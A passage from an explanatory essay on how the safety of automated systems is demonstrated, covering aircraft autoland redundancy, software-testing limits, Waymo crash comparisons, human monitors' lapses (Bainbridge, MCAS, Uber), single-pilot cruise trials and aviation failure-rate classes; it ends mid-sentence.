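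Engineers would also have to prove that β is below 0.07%. Showing this by observation would require data on several thousand channel failures, and reliable channels do not fail that often. In practice, engineers look for anything the channels share and separate it. In the DC-9 design that Saul and Wilson presented, the pilot, the copilot and the autopilot were three separate ways of controlling the approach. Saul and Wilson warned that this triple redundancy was only as good as the components the three shared and the prompt recognition of a failure. They put the autopilot and the captain's instruments on different electrical supplies so that one fault could not disable both.

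Some shared parts are outside the aircraft. All three of the Trident's channels steered by the same radio beam from the ground, and an aircraft taxiing near the transmitter can bend the beam by reflecting the signal. Controllers must therefore keep a protected area clear during automatic landings in fog, which reduces the number of aircraft an airport can handle. Howard later argued that air safety targets should cover aircraft, air traffic control, navigation and flight operations together, because assessing each separately was unlikely to produce further large improvements.

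### Software and the limits of testing

Redundancy works best against parts that wear out or break at random. Software instead fails when it meets a situation its programmers handled wrongly, so three copies of the same program will fail together.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) examines whether testing could demonstrate the reliability expected of the most critical aircraft systems, around one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand computers side by side would cut it to 340 years. The paper also rejects projecting reliability from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs, since the projection would run far beyond any data available to check it.

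Separate teams can write different programs for the same job, with the output decided by majority vote. Butler and Finelli concluded that this does not avoid the need for testing, because showing that the versions rarely fail together is as hard as showing that one version rarely fails. Knight and Leveson tested the approach in 1986 by having 27 programmers independently write versions of a missile-defence program, then running a million tests on them. The individual versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, evidently because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

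Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which combines evidence with beliefs held beforehand. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *n* successes the probability of another *m* successes in a row is

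**(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)**

After 2,000 clean landings, the chance of getting through the next 2,001 without an accident is one half. The chance of getting through the next ten million is about 1 in 5,000. In general, a system with a clean record has about even odds of running for the same length of time again without an accident.

Bayesians reply that engineers already know the design, have analysed its faults and have experience with similar systems, so a modest number of tests might confirm a well-founded belief that the system is reliable. This is correct in principle, but the conclusion can depend heavily on details of that prior belief that nobody can check.

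Suppose two engineers, Anna and Ben, both start out 90% sure that a landing system has no dangerous flaw. If there is a flaw, Anna considers every failure rate equally likely, while Ben thinks it would cause an accident once in 10,000 landings. After 2,000 landings without an accident, Anna's estimate of the risk on the next landing is 1 in 36 million, which is within the target. Ben's is 1 in 120,000, which is over 80 times too high. Their estimates differ because nearly all the flaws Anna was worried about would have caused an accident by now, but there was an 82% chance that Ben's would not.

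A cautious response is to use only the part of the belief that engineers can defend and assume the least favourable case for the rest. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao et al., 2019) applies this approach to self-driving cars. Good evidence about the design strengthens the conclusion, but a strong conclusion still requires strong confidence at the outset. For Anna and Ben, the useful next step would be to look for reasons to rule out Ben's kind of flaw, because more landings will not rule it out quickly.

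### Safer than what?

Britain's rail regulator compares new equipment with the staff it replaces, and aviation regulators similarly compare automatic landing with manual landing. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) requires automatic landing to be at least as safe, and the FAA specifies that the comparison is with a conventional landing by a pilot who can see. This is a demanding standard because pilots would not be landing by sight in fog. Comparing the system with pilots trying to land blind would have made the test much easier to pass and led to many more accidents.

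EASA also bars manufacturers from averaging the risk over landings that the system did not make. Suppose an airline lands automatically once in every 100 landings, and the system causes an accident in one of every million automatic landings. Averaged over all the airline's landings, the added risk is one in 100 million, a tenth of the British target, but passengers on the automatic landings face a risk ten times the target.

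Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

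A few deaths are almost certain over such distances, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate. Estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really were 20% safer than people, an 80% chance of showing it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars. They concluded that companies could not prove the cars were safe by test driving alone before putting them into use.

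Less serious crashes are far more frequent, which makes their rate much easier to measure. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Chance can explain very little of that gap. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, for example, they would have had 1,080 over this distance, and Waymo about 194. Random variation in Waymo's count would change the 82% by only two or three percentage points either way.

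The remaining uncertainty is about who counts as a comparable driver. Waymo's researchers set out their method in papers such as Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). It involves several choices:

- **Place.** The human figures come from the cities where Waymo operates and give more weight to the streets it uses most. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so a national average would be the wrong comparison.
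- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government, but people often do not report theirs. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo's researchers raise the human figure to compensate. Without the correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.
- **Unit.** A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. The researchers count vehicles on both sides, because dividing all human crashes by all human miles would understate how often a given car is in one.
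- **Blame.** They count every crash, including those in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo car.

These choices seem reasonable, and removing the most questionable one leaves a large reduction. But Waymo employees did most of this work. The most useful check is a 2024 analysis of insurance claims, which reflect legal responsibility for a crash, though Waymo was a partner in this study too, with the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, the study found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven cars in the same areas. The reduction was 90% compared with recent models only, which suggests that newer cars and better safety equipment explain little of the difference.

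Other critics object to the choice of an average driver. The human figures include people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that beating this average is not enough. A company could reduce total injuries while shifting some of the harm onto pedestrians, or its cars could make reckless mistakes that a careful driver would not. In 2022 Waymo's researchers tried a stricter comparison. They simulated a set of real fatal crashes and replaced one of the drivers with either Waymo's software or a model of a sober driver who never looks away. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software 75%. The set was small, and the result depends on the accuracy of Waymo's own simulation.

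Deaths remain the hardest part of the comparison. Even if Waymo's cars had never been in a fatal crash, 270 million miles would put the upper limit on their death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. By the end of 2025, the cars had been in at least two fatal crashes, in both of which another vehicle ran into the Waymo car. Two fatal crashes raise the upper limit to about 2.3 per 100 million miles. The record is strong evidence of fewer injuries. The large drop in serious crashes also makes fewer deaths likely, but the miles driven so far are not enough to prove it.

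### Where the evidence applies

A measured failure rate applies to a particular operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks in which the automation is allowed to run. It may be badly wrong elsewhere, because the mix of situations is different. Suppose a car fails once in a million miles on dry roads and once in 10,000 miles on snow. In a city with no snow, its measured rate will be one failure per million miles. If the company then moves the car to a city where 2% of driving is on snow, the rate triples, although neither the car nor its software has changed.

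Evidence gathered in one set of conditions can apply in another if the difference does not affect the machine. Fog stops a pilot from seeing the runway but hardly affects an autopilot that follows radio signals, so British airlines could collect evidence in clear weather, when the crew could see and take over. At first, Trident pilots let the autopilot control only the final levelling-off while they steered by hand. In June 1965 a Trident made the first automatic landing with passengers, and in May 1972 regulators approved the type for landings in dense fog. In effect, the airlines measured the failure rate in conditions where the crew were likely to catch a failure, and used the result to justify flying in conditions where they were unlikely to.

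Wind, the ground and the air all affect an autopilot. For each of these, regulators limit the approval to what the tests can support.

- **Wind.** The FAA expects flight tests up to the wind limits used in the simulation, typically a 25-knot headwind, a 15-knot crosswind and a 10-knot tailwind. EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* allows higher limits if the pilot can see the runway from at least 200 feet up and can be relied on to notice a poor approach.
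- **Ground.** A radio altimeter measures the height above whatever is directly below, so a cliff or sea wall just before the runway can mislead it. Manufacturers must examine such profiles, and some airports need their own evaluation.
- **Altitude.** Thin air changes how an aircraft handles. A manufacturer that has tested landings at 5,000 feet above sea level may use simulation to extend the approval to 8,000 feet. From 9,000 feet it may extend it only to 10,000, and at 11,000 it may not extend it at all.

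The rule of three also applies to each condition separately. If only 100 of 2,000 test landings took place in strong crosswinds, the upper limit for crosswind landings is 3 in 100, regardless of how the other 1,900 went. Kusano and colleagues left freeways out of both sides of their comparison, so their results support claims only about city streets. For much the same reason, regulators' permits for robotaxis name the areas and conditions in which the cars may drive. Similarly, an AI agent's score on a set of test tasks doesn't show how reliable it is when users give it different tasks.

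Changing the system can also invalidate old evidence. Waymo's 270 million miles cover many versions of its software, so the total is evidence about how well the company develops and checks its releases. That evidence applies to a new release only if the company has kept its checks up to standard.

Moving unchanged software into new conditions is just as risky. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software that had worked reliably on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up sideways speed much faster, and on its first flight in June 1996 a number grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The guidance computer shut down about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The backup computer, running the same program, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

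## What a human monitor catches and misses

Anyone who wants approval for a supervised system has to estimate both how often the system fails and how likely the human monitor is to catch a failure. The monitor's reliability is harder to measure, because the same person may react in seconds one day and miss the problem entirely the next.

### How much credit a monitor gets

Engineers call the allowance they make for human intervention "credit". Carmakers assign it under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars. For each possible fault, they rate how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver or others on the road could avoid the harm (controllability).

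| Controllability class | Share of drivers expected to avoid harm |
|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3, difficult to control | Under 90% |

The three ratings together determine a safety level, with D the strictest. A fault that could kill in everyday driving and is difficult to control falls in level D, where the target is less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. If at least 90% of drivers could control the same fault, it falls in level C, where the target is less than one in 10 million hours. The hardware is allowed to fail ten times as often because the manufacturer expects drivers to prevent nine accidents in ten.

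The evidence for a C2 rating can be thin. Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer can support the rating with a test in which all 20 drivers cope with the fault. By the rule of three, that result shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 85% of drivers would cope. Showing 99% would take about 300 drivers with no failures. The ratings also assume a driver who is trained, obeys the law and is not tired. Most people who are steering fit that description, but someone whose car has steered itself for the past hour may not.

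Analysts give operators at chemical plants and refineries similar credit, usually assuming that an operator who hears an alarm will fail to deal with the problem one time in ten. They assume a failure rate this low only if the alarm is clear and independent of the equipment that caused the problem, and the operator has practised the response and has enough time for it, often at least ten minutes. At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London in December 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling. The control-room alarms relied on the same gauge, so none sounded, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. Petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring 43 people.

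Nuclear safety analysts assume that operators diagnose faults more reliably when they have more time. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator estimates that a control-room crew is certain to fail to diagnose a sudden fault in the first minute. The chance of failure falls to 1 in 10 after ten minutes, 1 in 100 after twenty and 1 in 1,000 after thirty. These figures come largely from expert judgement, but they explain why many safety analyses do not count on operators at the start of an accident. Hasty action can also make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. Less than three minutes later, the operators cut the flow because a misleading instrument indicated that the reactor had too much water, and part of the core then melted.

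### Assumed reactions in the 737 MAX and the Uber test car

Boeing relied on pilots to counter faults in MCAS, an automatic function on its 737 MAX airliner. MCAS tilted part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high, so a faulty sensor could set it off by mistake. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. They therefore rated a false activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which regulators allow up to once in 100,000 flight hours. Regulators allow a "catastrophic" failure only once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged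 the result catastrophic.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew work out that they should switch off the motors that moved the tail surface, and they landed safely. The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft without him. They countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motors about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the surface back by hand, and all 157 people on board died.

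The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement of the tail alone. In the real flights, the failed sensor also shook the control column and triggered warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to diagnose several apparent problems at once. Their manual did not mention MCAS. Boeing's assumed reaction time of four seconds may have been realistic for a pilot who had one symptom and expected it, but the catch probability mattered for pilots who had several symptoms and did not expect them.

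Uber wrongly assumed that the safety driver monitoring its test car would be watching the road. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, the car was driving itself with the safety driver at the wheel when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to prevent violent stops for false alarms, and relied on the driver to deal with emergencies. The car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

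The driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and five months before the crash it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. A second person or routine checks of the recordings might have revealed, before anyone died, how little the drivers were watching the road.

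### Bainbridge's argument

People usually remain as monitors because designers cannot foresee everything. According to the National Research Council, engineers consider humans more flexible and creative than machines, and so better at handling the unexpected. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, found a contradiction in this reasoning. Bainbridge observed that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. The operator then has to watch a machine that was installed because it does the job better, and take over when it fails.

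Bainbridge slightly overstated the limits of attention in concluding from experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. In the best-known of these experiments, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that, so their attention declined but did not collapse. However, the jumps came many times an hour, whereas a good autopilot may not fail during a pilot's whole career.

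An alarm can alert a monitor whose attention has lapsed, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Plants also tried to keep operators attentive by having them log instrument readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without taking them in, much as a user can approve an AI agent's requests without reading them.

Taking over manual control is harder still. Manual skills fade without practice, especially the sense of how much to adjust a control and when, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. Manual operators also build up a mental picture of the process's current state. Bainbridge noted that they sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. A monitor who has to act at once does not have this picture. People call for manual control mainly when something is wrong, so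 an operator whose skills have faded has to handle a situation that requires more skill than usual.

A monitor often cannot check the machine's decisions either. If engineers can write down exactly how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster and use more information than a person can. Bainbridge inferred that the monitor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The monitor has no sound basis for judging this if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Engineers can make a machine slow and simple enough for a person to follow, but it may then lose some of its advantages.

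Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them regular practice on simulators. Engineers should design automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is out of control. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If nobody can make that response reliable and the damage would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. An automatic system that hardly ever needs help may require the most operator training, because operators get almost no practice on the job.

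Much of Bainbridge's 1983 argument is reasoning from general psychology, and she had few direct tests of how well people monitor automation. She warned that plants at the time were still benefiting from operators who had learned to run them by hand. A newly automated system may therefore have a good record that gets worse as those operators retire.

### Experiments on missed failures

About ten years later, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues at the Catholic University of America measured the effect directly. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), they gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. The researchers told the participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any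 fault it missed.

Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants the computer always caught 14 of them, leaving two for the human, and for others it caught nine, leaving seven. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants had ten seconds to press the right key for each fault the computer missed. The experiment lasted 12 blocks, and the computer detected no faults in the last two.

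Both the steady and the alternating groups had detected most faults when they did the task by hand. The difference between them was not significant in the first block with automation, but it was in every later block. The participants with alternating reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed, while those with steady reliability caught far fewer. When the automation shut down, the steady group improved but never caught up. The researchers attributed the difference to "complacency", meaning that the steady group had decided early on how the machine behaved and stopped checking.

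Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people. The gap in fault detection between steady and alternating reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, however, participants spent the two-hour experiment catching nearly every fault the automation missed, whatever the pattern of reliability. This suggests that people with other work to do shifted their attention away from the automated task because it seemed to need little supervision.

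The 1992 experiment did not show that people watch a more reliable machine less carefully, though this research is often summarized that way. Participants whose computer always caught 14 of 16 faults did no worse than those whose computer always caught nine. Only the steadiness of the computer's reliability made a difference. But the experiment had so few people on each pattern that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both machines were also very unreliable by practical standards, since even the better one missed a fault every five minutes. Later experiments with more realistic reliability did find much poorer monitoring.

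This result is hard for designers to apply, because people stayed alert when the machine's performance kept changing, and nobody would make an autopilot worse every ten minutes for that purpose. Bainbridge had already rejected adding artificial failures, because operators would stop trusting the machine. Handing the task back to people for short periods is more practical. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues switched tasks between human and machine every ten minutes and found no lasting loss of performance when people took over again, though ten minutes is too short for skills to fade.

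### How much a better machine gains

If monitors do become less vigilant as a machine becomes more reliable, improving the machine gives a smaller benefit than its failure rate suggests. Suppose an automatic system makes one error in 100 tasks and a monitor catches 80% of them. In 1,000 tasks, the system makes ten errors and two get through. Engineers then improve the system until it makes one error in 1,000 tasks, but the monitor, who now rarely sees an error, catches only 30%. On average, 0.7 errors now get through per 1,000 tasks, so making the machine ten times more reliable has cut uncaught errors only about threefold.

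| Errors by the machine | Share the monitor catches | Errors that get through per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.5 |

The percentages are illustrative, but in general a tenfold improvement in the machine can increase harm only if the monitor was catching more than 90% of its errors. If the monitor was catching 80%, the improved system is safer even if the monitor stops catching anything, because one error in 1,000 tasks gets through, half as many as before. With a monitor that caught 95%, the old system let through only 0.5 errors per 1,000 tasks. The better machine would then be less safe if its monitor caught only 30% of errors, since 0.7 per 1,000 would get through.

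Designers therefore have a reason to measure how well the monitor catches errors before improving the machine. If the monitor catches few errors, relying on a more reliable machine instead carries little risk. If skilled people catch nearly everything, a moderate improvement could make matters worse, and the machine may need to become reliable enough to work without them. The comparison also assumes that the errors are equally serious. If the improved machine mostly eliminates easy errors, those that remain may be more harmful and harder to spot.

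### Does more automation make failures worse?

Some researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls further. They hold that a higher degree of automation, in which the machine takes over more of the work or later stages of it, improves results while the machine works but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They rely on a 2014 meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier research, by Onnasch, Wickens and two others.

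The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by the outcome measure, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

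| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what is going on | −0.29 |

The signs match the prediction, although the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and because the method uses ranks, it does not measure how much worse people did. The effect was sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only supplies information with automation that also chooses what to do. There, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This fits Bainbridge's view that people keep their understanding of a process by making decisions about it. However, the individual results suggest that only two of the six experiments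 measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure is weak support for a design rule.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have studied operators in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the effect exists in real work. In a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they described losing confidence in such predictions after a series of simulator studies for the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so they doubt that experimental data can predict how well people will perform in complex systems. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis were also far removed from real work. All but four used students, and one of those four used Air Force staff who were new to the task.

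Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the prediction themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They had expert operators perform realistic tasks in a simulator of a full nuclear control room and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that features of the simulation, measures and results made this an inadequate test. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and remained sceptical.

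The two sides may be describing different kinds of monitor. Nuclear operators work in crews, follow written procedures and regularly practise handling failures on simulators, which is much of what Bainbridge recommended. If that training works, the trade-off should be small among them and large among students who learned the task that morning. But operators expect something to go wrong when they enter a simulator, and this weakness favours the sceptics. The experts' results are probably a better guide to a well-trained crew than the students' are, but they provide little reassurance about a driver or an office worker who has had no training and expects nothing to happen.

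Better displays might reduce the trade-off. Speakers at NASA have proposed making automation "transparent", so that people can see what it is doing and take over more easily while keeping its benefits. The meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display mattered, but it included too few experiments to settle the question.

### One pilot awake

Manufacturers of large airliners now want European regulators to let one pilot watch the automation alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. They aim to reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights, which today carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to examine whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the overall results. The industry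 calls these flights "eMCOs" and flights with a single pilot throughout "SiPOs".

The manufacturers argue that aircraft already largely fly themselves during the cruise, and that new equipment, procedures and training can make up for the absent colleague. A lone pilot would keep the autopilot on at all times and wake the other if the workload became too high or a difficult decision arose. Equipment would detect if the pilot fell ill and keep the aircraft stable until the other took over, and one manufacturer suggests that cabin crew also check on the pilot regularly. European guidance already allows one pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The main differences are that the new rest periods would last two to two and a half hours and that airlines would plan on them.

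The researchers tested the idea in two simulators. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment on sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. The researchers wanted ten crews to fly twice, once with an interrupted rest and once without. After ten months of recruiting, they had five crews, and each flew once. The researchers suggest that the unpaid early start and the political sensitivity of the subject put pilots off.

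The pilots arrived at three in the morning after an average of about three and a half hours of sleep. At half past six the first officer went to sleep in the seat, leaving the captain to fly. For three crews, air traffic control announced 67 minutes later that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine fire followed three minutes after the announcement. The other two crews completed the planned rest of two and a half hours and faced the same emergency 40 minutes after that, when both pilots were fully awake.

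| Average result | Rest interrupted (3 crews) | Rest completed (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to press the fire button | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Minutes to release the second extinguisher | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Minutes until the fire warning cleared | 6.1 | 2.3 |

Both groups took about the same time to complete the urgent actions, and the researchers did not consider the last action urgent. But one of the three first officers who had just woken felt unfit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs. The test was also mild, because the sleepers whose brain activity the researchers could record had woken from light sleep, and grogginess usually affects accuracy more than speed. The researchers did not analyse how well the crews chose an alternative airport, because that would have needed a larger sample.

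The pilots who had stayed awake were a greater concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue while alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One said the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken. Some of this fatigue came from the short night and a ban on coffee and snacks during the test. The test had no comparison crew flying normally, so nobody can tell how much came from being alone.

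In the other simulator, an Airbus A350, Rutten and colleagues gave lone pilots technical failures and a sick passenger. They report that workload became high for some pilots after a complex failure. In the medical emergency, pilots who woke their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited. One pilot chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and the crew noticed the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together. Most crews also found it hard to keep the waking pilot out of decisions for a fixed recovery period, which several considered unrealistic in an emergency.

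Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, but some emergencies allow far less time. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds, so a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask within that time.

Two pilots also watch each other. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American figures for the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. By the rule of three, a success rate below about 94% is unlikely. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The comparison exaggerates the danger of letting one pilot rest during cruise, because a second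 pilot is still on board. But the 51 pilots who landed safely were awake in the next seat, so their record does not apply to a sleeping colleague.

In a 1971 study that simulated subtle pilot incapacitation, the other pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice. If cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes, they would discover a sudden collapse after seven and a half minutes on average, and they might miss subtler signs such as confusion. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew at all. Rutten and colleagues found no existing equipment as good as a colleague at detecting the full range of problems. Cameras and eye trackers detect only some of them, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to the body.

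The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for two and a half hours, although healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours on average. A pilot who could not wait would have to hand control to someone who had just woken.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", mainly because of incapacitation, sleep inertia and the loss of cross-checking. They did not show that the flights are less safe. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems that would brief the returning pilot or detect illness, so they could not estimate how well these would work. The systems may work well, but EASA cannot give credit for equipment whose performance nobody outside the manufacturers can assess.

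The American task force of 1981 required proof from those who wanted a third person in the cockpit, while the researchers in 2025 required it from the manufacturers. The 2025 rule seems better when the person leaving the cockpit is the only one checking the other. But it also means that a few more simulator tests with five crews will not settle the question, because a sample of that size would almost certainly be too small to show a 50% rise in the accident rate from one-pilot cruising.

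## Limiting the damage one failure can do

Even alert and well-trained monitors let some failures through. What those failures cost depends on the blast radius: how many people or systems a failure reaches, how fast it spreads, how soon somebody stops it, and how much of the damage people can undo. For a failure that reaches new victims at a steady pace,

**damage = victims per minute × harm to each × minutes until it stops × share nobody can undo**

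Suppose an online shop's software starts paying 100 customers a minute £20 refunds they never asked for. If staff stop it after 30 minutes and the bank recalls 90% of the money, the shop loses 100 × £20 × 30 × 0.1 = £6,000. Halving the number of refunds per minute, the size of each refund, the time taken to stop them or the share of the money not recovered would halve the loss.

Stopping early matters even more when a failure spreads. If a fault starts on one server and the number of affected servers doubles every five minutes, it reaches 64 servers after half an hour. Stopping it after 15 minutes would hold it to eight servers and cut the total damage to about a ninth.

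### Where "one in a billion" comes from

Aviation regulators require failures that would do more damage to be rarer, because a crash can't be undone. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures into five classes by severity.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
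| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Above minor, each class of failure has a probability limit 100 times stricter than the class below it. If a hazardous failure kills two people and a catastrophic one kills 200, each class at its limit contributes two expected deaths per ten million flight hours.

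The strictest limit dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They therefore wanted all of Concorde's systems together to cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud. Sharing the total equally among them gave each a limit of one in a billion hours.

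*Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four in ten million, which regulators tightened to one in ten million because they wanted new aircraft to be safer. Both accounts use the same round figures, 10% of the accident rate and 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so the limit is best understood as a convention that has worked well. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended risk.

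A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. Over those hours, a single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring, and 100 such conditions would be expected to cause nine accidents. The FAA does not treat its figures as accident targets. A manufacturer also cannot rely on a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

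The ban on catastrophic single failures protects passengers when engineers underestimate how often a part fails. If they think a part fails once in a billion hours and it really fails once in a million, testing will probably not reveal the error before the aircraft enters service, but an aircraft that can fly without the part will survive the failure. The ban did not apply to MCAS because Boeing rated its failure as less than catastrophic.

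### The same crash in different places

An airliner crash is catastrophic almost anywhere because there are people on board, but the harm from a drone crash depends on who is underneath. In 2011 an international group of aviation regulators nevertheless based a draft rule for drones on the airliner rule. They treated any failure that prevented safe flight as catastrophic, and set one permitted rate of such failures for each type of drone, wherever it flew.

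Clothier and Wu (2012), in *A Review of System Safety Failure Probability Objectives for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tested the draft with Australian census data and a simple model:

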